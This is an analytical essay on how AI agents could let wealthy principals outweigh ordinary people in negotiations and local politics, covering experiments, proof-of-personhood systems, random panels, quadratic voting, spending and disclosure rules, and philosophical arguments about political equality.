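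For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the better agent was worth around 12% or 13% of the price on each deal. Employees exchanged goods only according to one of the runs in which every agent was Opus, so nobody lost money to a better agent. But the employees did not know which run was real when they judged the results.

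People with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. A user who sees only her own deal cannot tell that a better agent would have paid $2 less. This casts doubt on Krier's expectation that competition will weed out bad agents because users will quickly spot them and switch.

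Giving everyone the same model might not produce equal results either. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that in an experimental market by Imas and colleagues, where people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them, results varied more than when people negotiated in person. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, though with 69 people the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

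People who lack time may get the best results by handing the task over to an AI completely. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three, with an AI that could advise, coach or act for them. The AI's proposals created larger combined gains than people's own proposals, but people who received them as advice often changed or ignored them. Groups did better when the AI acted directly. However, combined gains don't show how the gains were divided, and a person who hands over completely gives up the chance to catch a mistake.

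Sending an assistant may itself put a person at a disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled human earned about 7 pence more from two-player agreements than players labelled AI. In one version, proposers labelled human offered 3.3 points to an opponent labelled human and 2.4 to one labelled AI. A resident who turns up in person might therefore get a better offer than her assistant would. A company's agents would face the same prejudice if they disclosed that they were AI.

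These experiments show that a better agent gets a better price. None of them varied the number of agents on a side, so they provide almost no evidence on whether five thousand agents beat one. Sending ten agents to haggle with the same seller would mostly repeat the same request, since the negotiation ends in a single contract.

The number of agents matters more for how many negotiations a principal can hold. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could not afford to deal with individually. A developer could make a separate offer to each of 500 residents and use what it learned from the first hundred to bargain with the rest. Each resident's assistant would have information from only one negotiation unless the residents had agreed to share. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that unequal agents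 could widen inequality simply by interacting so often, because small advantages add up over many deals.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies: basic services for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Both would reduce gaps in the quality of people's agents but not in how many agents each person has.

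### What extra agents add to one task

Sharp and colleagues report that adding agents can improve performance on complex tasks, with larger gains on harder ones, and that teams working in parallel can finish sooner without losing accuracy. Adding similar agents brings diminishing returns, but gains can compound when the agents become more varied and better coordinated at the same time.

A simple model explains why difficulty matters. Suppose each agent makes one independent attempt to find a legal flaw in a planning application and succeeds with probability *q*. The chance that at least one of *n* agents finds it is

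1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Chance that one agent finds the flaw | 1 agent | 500 agents | 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 5% | 39% |

A handful of agents is enough to find a flaw that is easy to spot. Running 5,000 agents instead of 500 makes a real difference only when the flaw is so obscure that 500 would probably miss it.

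The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model often fail in the same way. If there is a 40% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot that all the copies share, adding more copies cannot raise the chance of success above 60%. The formula also assumes that somebody recognises the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. A computer can check mathematical proofs, but a lawyer may have to read the legal arguments.

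### Five hundred residents against five thousand agents

Suppose a developer wants to build a warehouse beside a neighbourhood of 500 people. Each resident has one assistant, and the developer has 5,000 agents of the same quality. Planning rules vary, but assume the council must answer every relevant objection, residents can speak at a hearing, elected councillors vote on the application, and anyone directly affected can challenge the decision in court.

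The residents gain most from having assistants at all. The application may come with 3,000 pages on traffic, noise and drainage, which hardly anyone would read without an assistant. One assistant can read all of them and explain to its user how the warehouse would affect her street.

The developer has the advantage in harder searches, and it is larger than the number of agents implies. If each assistant spends an hour a day on the case, the residents use 500 agent-hours a day, while the developer can use 120,000. If an agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a particular flaw in an hour, the developer will almost certainly find it on the first day and can correct the application before anybody objects. A long consultation period helps the side with less computing, because the residents have a 5% chance of finding the flaw on the first day but a 78% chance over 30 days, provided their assistants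 divide up the work instead of all checking the same pages.

Extra agents add much less to drafting. The developer needs one good application, perhaps a tailored letter to each councillor, and a reply to each objection. If all 500 residents object, 500 agents can write the replies at once, and the other 4,500 have nothing to add. The residents' assistants run out of useful work too. If there are 40 relevant grounds for refusing permission, the assistants will cover them all long before the five-hundredth objection.

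The developer could use its spare agents to produce revised drawings and new technical studies, all of which council staff have to read. The residents' assistants could keep up, but the staff might not, so the residents also need the council to have capable agents.

Testimony depends on people, so the developer cannot gain more local witnesses by buying more computing. A resident can tell the hearing that she has seen children cross where the lorries would turn, and an assistant can help her prepare. The developer can pay expert witnesses, but none of its agents has lived on the street. Additional witnesses become less useful once several have described the same crossing.

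Agents have no votes either, whereas the 500 residents can vote against a councillor at the next election. A court challenge requires standing, the legal right to bring a case, which people usually have only if the decision affects them. The 5,000 agents act for one developer and have no standing of their own. But one affected resident is normally enough to bring a challenge, so the other 499 mainly help pay the legal fees.

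If the council doesn't check, the developer can get around some of these limits by having its agents pose as residents. It can also apply again after losing. A revised application costs little when agents prepare it. The residents' assistants can read every new version, but the residents have to give up another evening to testify, and fewer may come to the fourth hearing than to the first.

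## Rules that count persons instead of messages

If a council counts each person once, no matter how many messages it receives, a developer gains little by having its agents pose as residents. Other rules limit what a rich principal can spend, or give everyone else something to spend. These rules block different routes to influence, and few have been seriously tested against AI agents.

### Proving that an account belongs to one person

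Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to one distinct human, ideally without revealing who. *Personhood credentials* (2024) sets out a detailed design. It relies on two things that AI cannot do: pass as a person offline, and break modern cryptography. For a resident who wants to comment on the night-delivery ban, it would work like this:

1. **Issue.** She applies to an issuer, such as a tax office. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it has not given her a credential before. The evidence has to trace back to something that happened offline, such as the steps she once took to get a passport.
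2. **Presentation.** Her phone sends the council a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing the credential itself. It also sends a pseudonym that she uses only with this council.
3. **Checking.** The council's software verifies the proof and looks for earlier comments under that pseudonym. If it finds one, it rejects the new comment.
4. **Renewal.** The credential expires after a while, so a thief or a buyer cannot use it indefinitely.

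The council learns only that the commenter has a valid credential and has not commented before. The issuer doesn't learn that she used the credential, and the council and the issuer could not trace the comment to her even if they pooled their records. She appears under different pseudonyms on other websites. But the credential doesn't prevent ordinary tracking, so her browser may still identify her.

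*Personhood credentials* favours having several issuers, each giving a person one credential, so that no single body decides who counts as a person. If the council accepted three issuers, the logistics company's director could comment three times, which is still a problem but a much smaller one than five thousand comments.

The same method could enforce parity on a particular website. A resident could lend her proof to her AI agent, and the site could allow one agent per person, or recognise that forty agents act for the same person without learning that person's name.

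Cheaper systems ask people to complete a task online to show that they are human. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) points out that a determined person can often complete the task twice in a row under two names. A system can prevent this by making everybody do the task at the same time, since one person can't do it under both names at once.

### Renting people

Idena, a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) launched in August 2019, used simultaneous tests of this kind to try to give each person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all its users had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, report that bots failed to create fake accounts up to May 2022, and estimate that even unusually quick people could maintain no more than two or three accounts each.

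The puzzles worked as intended, but by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. Many of these "puppeteers" had paid real people to solve the puzzles and hand over the keys to their accounts. The network's rewards for taking part, $2 to $14 for half an hour's work, made this worthwhile.

Idena tried to prevent the sale of accounts by locking away 20% of each account's earnings. A seller could withdraw that money after the sale, and the withdrawal cancelled the account. Because this made buying accounts risky, puppeteers kept paying people for their time instead.

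Two of the three researchers hold Idena's tokens and one of them founded the project, but their findings are unfavorable to it. The main difficulty in applying the findings to politics is that a puppeteer on Idena collected the rewards from each account, while a company that rents commenters gets no income from them.

In the earlier example with *r* = 0.5, the company had 81% of the influence when an identity cost 26 cents. At $14 per identity, it would have 37% and would need about 71,000 people. If the council accepted people from anywhere, the company could recruit them wherever wages are lowest. The council can prevent this by also requiring proof of residence, which a person can present along with a personhood credential. The company would then have to find its 71,000 people among the town's 200,000 adults, half of whom support the ban. The price would rise, and someone would probably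 tell a newspaper about the recruiting. Proof of personhood therefore restores some of the check that human workers used to provide, because the company needs people who can refuse.

There is also some evidence of a trade in credentials themselves. A Chinese outlet reported in 2023 that sellers were offering iris scans for use with the identity system Worldcoin for less than $30, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. The report did not establish that the scans were genuine or that anyone had registered with them. Worldcoin denied having a problem with traded scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud involving its credentials.

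*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests comparing such systems by how much an attacker must pay for a second approved identity, a third and so on. Ideally, the first identity would be free and the second would be impossible to get at any price.

These rules do not affect a rich principal that speaks in its own name, or a campaign like Philip Morris's, in which real customers each sent one response.

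### People without credentials, and the power of issuers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that *Personhood credentials* cites. If credential issuers relied on such documents, these people would at first be unable to get a credential, and refugees could find it especially hard to get or keep one. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics, whose unverified posts would then be easier to dismiss as fake.

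Issuers would have considerable power even if they excluded nobody. A dishonest issuer could create 5,000 extra credentials for its own use, and the privacy that protects honest users would make the fraud harder to trace. *Personhood credentials* recommends outside audits and letting people choose among issuers. Schroeder and colleagues warn that verification badges on social media could also draw attention away from ordinary people. A credential that everyone can get should be less likely to do so.

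### Deployment in 2026

The best-known private system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It offers several levels of checking, including a selfie, a government document and an iris scan by a device called an Orb, and each website chooses the level it requires. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives the company's figure of 17.9 million sign-ups in April, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America.

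About 0.2% of the world's population has a credential from World. At that rate, a town with 200,000 adults would have a few hundred holders, so a council that required the credential would turn away nearly everyone.

World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries in October (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026), but people still have to visit an Orb to prove that they are unique. The company has also discussed letting people delegate their proofs to AI agents, so that a website could limit use per person. Its partners include Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign. In October it also launched a product for banks, but it did not name a bank that was using it (Abrams, *World launches World ID suite for banks*, 2026).

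By June 2025, Spain and Hong Kong had banned World's operations, and Germany and Argentina had investigated them, according to Fortune (2025). Indonesia blocked World's services the same year. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the US National Defense University, warns that whoever controls the Orbs could gain a global system for tracking and profiling people. World says it does not store biometric data.

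The European Union plans to reach far more people with a digital identity wallet, an optional phone app that can confirm facts about its user. Every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three that had by September. A Latvian official has since said that practically no country will meet the deadline and that the wallet is likely to arrive in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). In Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), digital rights groups said that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

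### Weighing reasons

A council that cannot verify who is commenting can ignore the number of comments and consider only the arguments. Staff or software remove duplicates, group comments that make the same point, and write one answer to each group. American law already gives more weight to the substance of comments than to their number, and in October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, asked for views on how agencies process comments, as Marcum and Paine note.

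Software can do much of the grouping. In 2025 the UK government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. Nobody is known to have tried to fool the software in that consultation.

Grouping deals with copies, but agents can also write 5,000 comments that each raise a different technical point. If an official needs 20 minutes to answer each one, answering them all takes about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. An agency can ignore points that fall below a threshold of relevance, but it has to read each point first, and a court may later disagree with its judgment. It could also limit the number of pages per submitter, but that again requires knowing who the submitters are.

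The method also discards information that elected officials need. If the council is deciding how much noise to allow, it matters whether the noise keeps 50 people awake or 50,000. A list of arguments doesn't include that number, so the council has to find it another way.

### Asking people chosen at random

A random sample can estimate the share of residents who support the ban. The council picks names from a list of residents and asks those people what they think, so it does not matter how many messages anybody else sends. A sample of 1,000 is accurate to within about three percentage points, as long as most of the people chosen reply. A panel of 100 is accurate only to within about ten points, but its members have time to study the question and hear from both sides.

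Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, for example, considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Its members were 99 citizens and a judge who chaired the meetings. A recruitment company recruited the citizens door to door to match the population in age, sex, region and social class. The assembly received about 13,000 written submissions, which could inform the members but did not count as votes. Of those voting, 64% recommended making abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. In the referendum of May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban.

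The close match shows that a small panel can reach a conclusion that the wider public then accepts on a bitterly disputed subject. It does not prove that the panel measured public opinion accurately, because the two votes were on different questions and the assembly's recommendation may have swayed some voters.

In the Irish case, the organisers discovered in early 2018 that a recruiter had filled seven places through personal contacts, though those members had joined after the work on abortion ended. A principal that bribed a recruiter would get far more influence for its money than one that ran thousands of agents.

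Selection by post is harder to corrupt, because the company could not put itself on the invitation list however many agents it ran. But few people respond. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent invitations to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people said they were willing to attend. The organisers then chose 110 of them to match the population on several measures, including concern about climate change. This balancing can't correct for every difference between people who accept and people who don't.

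The company could try to persuade the panel's members. Its $2 million comes to $10 for each of the town's 200,000 adults, but $20,000 for each member of a panel of 100. With that much money, agents could study every member's public posts and arrange for friendly strangers to start conversations. Organisers can make this harder by keeping names secret until the panel has finished and by meeting over a few weekends instead of many months. Random selection gives no protection against earlier persuasion. If the company's advertisements have already persuaded half the town, about half the respondents to a good survey will agree with the company.

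### Square-root rules

A survey that counts heads gives the same weight to someone who barely cares and someone whose bedroom faces the lorry route. Quadratic voting tries to take strength of feeling into account. Each person receives the same number of credits to spread over several questions, and

cost of *v* votes on one question = *v*² credits.

Suppose everyone has 100 credits. The resident whose bedroom faces the route spends all of hers on the ban and gets 10 votes. Nine neighbours who slightly prefer cheaper deliveries spend one credit each and get 9 votes between them, so she wins. But she has no credits left to vote on the swimming pool or the school crossing.

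Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to choose among 107 bills that needed money. Each member had 100 tokens, and a bill on equal pay came first with 60 votes. The members all knew each other, so nobody could vote under a false name. In an open online vote, someone who invented a resident would get another 100 tokens, enough for 10 more votes on a single bill.

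Quadratic funding applies the square root to donations. A public or charitable fund tops up what people give, so that

total for a project = (the sum of the square roots of all donations)².

If 100 residents give $1 each to a campaign for quiet streets, it receives 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the fund. If the company gives $100 to its own project in one payment, the project receives $100 and no top-up. If it gives the same $100 under 100 names, the project receives $10,000. (Real funds are limited, so they scale these amounts down.)

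Gitcoin, an organisation that has used quadratic funding to support open-source software since 2019, ran into this problem and built a system that scores donors on evidence of their identity. Checking identities solves only part of the problem, because these rules need each account to belong to a unique person "acting under their own agency", as *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* puts it. The company could pay 100 real people $14 each, Idena's top rate, to give $1 each on its behalf. It would spend $1,500, including the donations, and its project would receive $10,000.

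### Spending limits

A spending limit directly restrains a rich principal, even one that speaks openly. A limit on computing alone would barely restrain a campaign to change minds, because computing made up less than 2% of the cost of a persuasive conversation in the field experiment on Meta. A limit on all spending would also cover advertisements and other ways of finding listeners. If that limit were $100,000 and the residents still spent $20 each, the company's share of the influence at *r* = 1 would fall from 50% to about 5%.

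The company could get around the limit by funding twenty friendly organisations with $100,000 each, so the rule has to count an organisation's spending against the limit of whoever funds it. The limit could also hurt the residents if they pooled their $2 million in one association, because the association could spend no more than the company.

The UK limits what parties and other campaigners may spend on elections. A party may spend about £54,000 for each constituency it contests in a general election. European human rights law restricts how low such limits can go. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found that a £5 limit on what an unauthorised person could spend on informing voters about candidates violated freedom of expression.

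American law leaves much less room to limit spending. The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that the government may limit contributions to candidates but generally may not limit what people spend on their own campaigning. Two years later, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, it struck down a state law that stopped companies from spending on referendums. An American town therefore could not limit what the logistics company spent on a referendum about night deliveries.

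Even in countries with strict limits, the rules mostly cover elections and referendums. If councillors decide the matter themselves, the company can usually spend as much as it likes.

### Labels and the name of the funder

Disclosure rules let people speak but require them to say who or what is speaking. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. This law would probably cover a referendum on the delivery ban, but not comments sent to councillors. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

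Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that these labels do little to reduce persuasion in a single conversation. Readers benefit more from knowing that a hundred accounts have the same funder, because they may then discount those accounts, much as listeners did in Harkins and Petty's committee experiment.

British law requires digital political advertisements to show who promoted them and on whose behalf. An EU regulation on political advertising, in full effect since October 2025, requires a notice naming the sponsor and the amount paid. It covers attempts to influence local lawmaking as well as elections, so it could apply to advertisements about night deliveries. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which makes it harder for both the company and the residents to buy exposure.

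Honest campaigns will comply with such rules, but enforcing them against dishonest operators requires detection. Schroeder and colleagues propose constant monitoring for accounts that act together, with outside audits because they expect platforms to be half-hearted about removing fake accounts that inflate their figures. They expect detection to raise an attacker's costs but not to stop every attack. Agents can learn to imitate real grassroots campaigns, which also makes real campaigns more likely to be mistaken for fakes.

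Requiring speakers to give their names also burdens honest people. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a local school tax. It called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". An employee of the logistics company who supports the delivery ban has an obvious reason to want to stay anonymous. A rule that requires names only from those who spend above a certain amount would not apply to her.

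### Equal budgets for computing

A government could give everyone else computing power instead of limiting the company. Tomašev and colleagues describe a version in which each user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency and bids for shared resources, such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an "envy test" for fair division. After the auction, nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. For example, one resident might spend her budget on searching planning documents while her neighbour spends his on making films, and neither would want to swap.

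Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not guarantee equal results, because a better agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same computing. People who have no agent, or don't want one to take part, would need another way to make their preferences count. The proposal has not been tried with the public.

A grant also does less if the company can still buy computing elsewhere, because equal grants produce equal influence only when no other computing counts. Giving each of the town's 200,000 adults $20 of computing a month would cost $48 million a year. The 100,000 who support the ban would receive a total of $2 million a month, which matches the company's budget. But if they spent only a tenth of it on the ban, the company would still have 91% of the influence at *r* = 1.

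The scheme's effect depends heavily on whether people may sell their allotments. Altman proposed in 2024 that everyone should receive a share of a future model's computing, which they could use, sell or donate. Selling would help a resident who needs groceries more than an agent. It would also help the company, because a single allotment has almost no effect on the outcome, so a purely self-interested resident would sell it for very little. The company could buy thousands, and the scheme would become a small cash payment to residents, with influence again depending on money. Tomašev and colleagues say regulators would have to control the exchange of agent currency for ordinary money, though their main concerns are financial instability and how well agents coordinate.

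A ban on selling allotments would be hard to enforce, because a resident could keep the allotment in her own name and, for a fee, tell her agent to do what the company wants. Secret ballots discourage vote buying because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted. An agent's activity log would let the buyer check, so a ban would work only if residents could not prove to anyone how they had used their allotments.

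### Which rule answers which route

| Rule | Changing minds | Appearing to be many | Acting for someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | No effect on open speakers | Stops invented people, not paid ones | Can limit agents per person on one website |
| Weighing reasons | Helps whoever has the best arguments | Stops copies, not varied comments | Agents can overload staff with distinct points |
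| Random selection | Opinion can shift beforehand, and members are targets | Stops it if selection is honest | No effect |
| Square-root rules | No direct effect | Makes it worse unless identities are secure | No effect |
| Spending limits | Reduce paid reach, where the law allows them | Work only if the funder is known | Rarely apply |
| Disclosure | Little effect in one conversation | Exposes a shared funder who complies | Little effect |
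| Equal budgets | Help people reply | No effect | Help most, unless people can sell them |

These rules are most effective at stopping one actor from appearing to be many. A council could survey a random sample of residents to learn how many support the ban, and read grouped comments to learn why. Neither step requires a new identity system, and together they would make five thousand fake residents nearly useless. The company could still try to change residents' minds before the survey, and few laws limit how much it can spend on this outside elections.

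These rules do least to limit agents that file, appeal and negotiate in their principal's own name. The most useful remedies for that are probably ordinary procedural limits on each principal. In England, for example, a planning authority can decline to consider an application that closely resembles ones refused in the previous two years. Such a rule can spare residents repeated hearings on similar proposals, however many agents the developer uses.

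## Is it wrong for influence to follow spending, and what would it do to moral change?

The logistics company spends its own money, and when its agents speak in its name they deceive nobody. Anyone who wants to restrict them has to explain what the company would be doing wrong. Philosophers who think that wealth should not buy political influence usually rely on an argument of this form:

1. Every citizen has a claim to an equal opportunity to influence political decisions.
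2. When wealth buys influence, people with less wealth have less opportunity.
3. Nothing that comes of this inequality is good enough to justify it.
4. So political influence should not follow wealth.

The argument concerns opportunity, so a resident who could write to the council but prefers to watch football has no complaint. Estlund makes this point in *Political Quality* (2000), where he sets out the argument in order to attack it.

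### Why citizens might have a claim to equal influence

The political philosopher John Rawls allowed unequal incomes if the inequality benefits the worst off. He was stricter about political liberties such as voting and standing for office. He said these must have "fair value", meaning that people with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing government, whatever their wealth or class. One of his reasons was that politics has limited room, just as the councillor can read only 100 letters a week, so people with more money can crowd out people with less. This doesn't happen when somebody buys a better coat. In *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?*, Edmundson finds that Rawls never stated the full reasoning clearly, and reconstructs it from two separate strands.

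Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that residents disagree about what would be fair to everyone, and that each tends to confuse fairness with what suits people like themselves. If one group decides, the others cannot see that their interests counted equally. An equal say is a form of equal treatment that even the losers can recognise. Christiano concludes, in a passage that Estlund quotes, that justice requires "equal resources to influence decisions" about the shared features of a society.

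Kolodny (2023) argues that support for democracy and opposition to corruption both rest on a claim not to stand below others in a social hierarchy. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, extends this beyond official decisions, arguing that people have a complaint if others have more opportunity to shape the material and symbolic frameworks that everyone lives within. Moral debate seems to be part of those frameworks, so the argument would cover a campaign to change the town's moral views as well as one to change its bylaws.

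Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit object instead to domination, which is living under someone else's unchecked power even if that person never uses it. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) compares the republican ideal with Kolodny's. If the company could win any council vote by switching on its agents, a republican would worry even before it switched any on.

Giving each person one assistant would address some of these reasons more than others. Christiano is concerned partly that people need resources to work out what their own interests are, and a good assistant provides many of those resources, however many the company has. Kolodny objects to differences in relative standing, so that objection remains as long as the company can do far more than a resident can.

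### Dworkin's distinction between impact and influence

Ronald Dworkin accepted that great wealth gives some people too much political influence, but denied that influence should be equal. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), he distinguishes impact from influence. Impact is the difference a person can make alone, by voting one way or the other. Influence also includes the difference they can make by leading others to believe or vote as they do. In a referendum on night deliveries, the company's director and a night nurse each have one vote, so their impact is equal. If the director's agents change 500 other votes, the director has far more influence.

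Equal impact doesn't fully explain what people value in democracy. A citizen still has one vote if the government censors her, or if a rival owns a newspaper and she can't afford one. One might conclude that democracy also requires equal influence.

Dworkin resists this by asking what is wrong with the political influence of a Rockefeller. One answer is that nobody should have so much more influence than anybody else. Another is that nobody should have so much more money, and that political influence is an especially bad result of an unjust fortune because it helps the owner keep and enlarge that fortune. To separate the two answers, Dworkin imagines a society where wealth is fairly distributed but some people still have more influence. They may have spent more of their equal shares on campaigning, studied harder, or lived in a way that makes others trust them. He finds nothing objectionable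 about their greater influence, and infers that the real objection to Rockefeller's influence is that his fortune is unjust.

He also thinks equal influence would spoil political argument. People who argue from conviction care whether their conclusion is true. If they had to stop once they had used up their fair share of influence, campaigning would become "a pointless minuet of deference".

This argument is persuasive for the trusted neighbour but less so for the company, because Dworkin is defending citizens who act on moral convictions, and the company is trying to protect $8 million. Its agents have no convictions about lorries for a limit to stifle, since they would argue just as hard for the ban if told to. A rich person who sincerely believes in night deliveries is a harder case, and there Dworkin objects only to how that person became so rich.

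Egalitarians can also accept the point about trusted neighbours and keep their conclusion. The New Rambler's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform* criticises the legal scholar Richard Hasen's ideal of "equality of inputs" for failing to distinguish between sources of unequal influence. Estlund similarly observes that nobody regrets the extra influence of a person who offers good reasons. He therefore defines the egalitarian ideal more narrowly, so that wealth and social rank should not affect influence but eloquence may. Meeting this ideal would not make influence equal. *Public Choice and Political Equality* argues that political inequality would still be a significant problem if everyone were equally rich.

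Dworkin moved some way towards the egalitarians. Estlund quotes him writing in 1996 that citizens need a "fair and reasonably equal opportunity" to command attention for their views.

### Whether unequal influence improves decisions

Estlund rejects the premise that nothing could justify the inequality. His argument distinguishes input, the absolute amount that someone contributes to political debate, from influence, that person's fraction of the total. Everyone's input can rise at once, but one person's influence can rise only if someone else's falls. He argues that more debate tends to produce better decisions. An audience would learn more from a debate in which one side spoke for 60 minutes and the other for 50 than from one in which each side had two minutes.

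He illustrates this with a city of 200,000 voters. Suppose the city could raise at most $5 per voter through equal contributions. It then sells vouchers that each give $50 to a campaign. A voter's first voucher costs $50, the second $87.50, and the fifth almost $469. Suppose 5% of voters buy vouchers, with equal numbers buying one, two, three, four and five. The profit then pays for free vouchers worth about $14 for each voter who buys none. The result is as follows.

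| | Equal contributions | With vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Total input | $1 million | $5.1 million |
| Smallest individual input | $5 | $19 |
| Largest individual input | $5 | $255 |
| Influence of the 5% who buy vouchers | 5% | 30% |

Everyone puts in more than before, but voters who buy nothing see their share of the total fall by about a quarter. Estlund thinks better decisions could be worth that loss.

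The company's five thousand agents don't meet Estlund's conditions. For the sake of argument, he grants that a departure from equality improves decisions only if it gives everyone more input. When the company spends another million dollars on agents, the residents receive nothing to reply with. Estlund also warns that people with the power to slant decisions in their own favour will often do so, sometimes without realising it. His argument supports taxing the company's political spending to subsidise the residents', rather than letting influence follow spending.

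The assumption that more debate is better also looks weaker when agents write the messages. Writing in 2000, when people still had to write political messages themselves, Estlund defended repetition as an aid to learning but conceded that beyond some point people may become confused or stop listening. A council with a staff of six and a hundred thousand submissions is probably beyond that point.

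Estlund says that unequal influence is disrespectful only when disrespect is the reason for it. This answers the objection that unequal influence expresses contempt, but not Kolodny's objection to hierarchy, because someone can rank below others even if nobody created the hierarchy out of contempt.

### Free speech and the listener's judgment

In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the US Supreme Court gave the best-known reply to the egalitarian argument. It reasoned that effective political speech costs money, so a limit on spending is a limit on speech. It called the idea of restricting some people's speech to raise the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". New America's *Political Opportunity* explains that American courts have accepted some limits that prevent corruption but reject political equality as a reason for limits.

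Rawls thought the Court was badly mistaken. He compared limits on political spending to rules of order at a meeting, which protect discussion by restricting how long people may speak. He would have allowed such limits if they ignored the content of speech and placed no unfair burden on any political group. The comparison fits a planning hearing, which has a chair and a fixed end time, better than it fits public debate in general, which has no chair and can go on for years.

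Some people object to campaign rules on grounds of property rather than speech, saying that owners may spend their money as they like. Law & Liberty's *Campaign-Finance Law, the State of Nature, and the Nirvana Fallacy* contains the reply that people accumulate large fortunes with the help of state laws and protection, so strong property rights are a form of regulation too. This weakens the claim that campaign rules interfere with a natural order, but it does not affect the argument from speech.

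A more practical worry is that councillors who limit campaigning decide how much their own critics may campaign. Freiman warns in *Equal Political Liberties* that proposed remedies may make political inequality worse. A rule would do this if well-advised companies could comply with it more easily than residents' groups.

Defenders of spending also say that money pays only for a chance to be heard. If the company convinces residents, they have changed their own minds, and their votes still decide the outcome. This defense is partly right. Kolodny sees nothing undemocratic in representatives who use rational argument to influence the public's judgment, as long as they avoid deception and manipulation. Arguing openly for night deliveries respects the people who hear the argument, even if the company spent $2 million to make it.

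But listeners can judge only the arguments that reach them, so a side that fills the available attention influences the verdict before they start judging. Judgment also protects listeners poorly when they can't tell false claims from true ones, as in the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders. And it plays no part when a planning officer settles to avoid dealing with another forty appeals.

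### Whether rich people cancel each other out

Rich people's spending would change little only if they were divided on each question in the same way as everybody else. Suppose that 60% of the public supported a policy but 70% of the money was spent opposing it. Influence that followed spending would then reverse the result, even though rich people were competing with each other on both sides.

*Political Inequality*, a Social Science Research Council essay, describes research suggesting that US federal policy responds fairly strongly to the preferences of affluent people but weakly, if at all, to those of the middle class and the poor. This could not happen if affluent people's preferences cancelled each other out. The pattern doesn't show that spending is the cause, because officials may be affluent themselves and share the same views. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact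 of Wealth* finds that the share of US political contributions that comes from wealthy people has grown almost fivefold, and that politicians who receive more of this money are more likely to vote in line with wealthy people's interests. The study argues that the effect is causal.

Law & Liberty's *The Rich Do Not Distort Democracy as Much as Other Groups* takes the opposing view. Even if other groups do have more undue influence, that would not make the company's advantage over the residents any fairer. Many local disputes also have no second rich party, because somebody may have a fortune invested in lorries while nobody has a comparable financial stake in quiet nights.

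### Speaking louder and pretending to be many

Critics of AI campaigns often conflate two wrongs. A company that repeatedly sends every resident signed letters is promoting its view more than they can promote theirs, but if it sends the council letters from a thousand invented residents, it is lying about how many people agree with it.

The egalitarian argument is needed only to explain what is wrong with loudness. Impersonation is wrong for the same reasons as other lies, and would be wrong even if everyone were equally rich. The student who sent 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names was not rich. He deceived officials about public opinion and harmed people who had written honestly, because officials who discover invented letters start to doubt the real ones. A campaign that uses real people's names without permission also wrongs those people by faking their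 opinions.

Impersonation also differs from anonymity. An employee who posts one unsigned leaflet against her company hides who she is, but readers still count one leaflet. If she posts fifty in different handwriting, she falsely suggests that fifty people wrote them.

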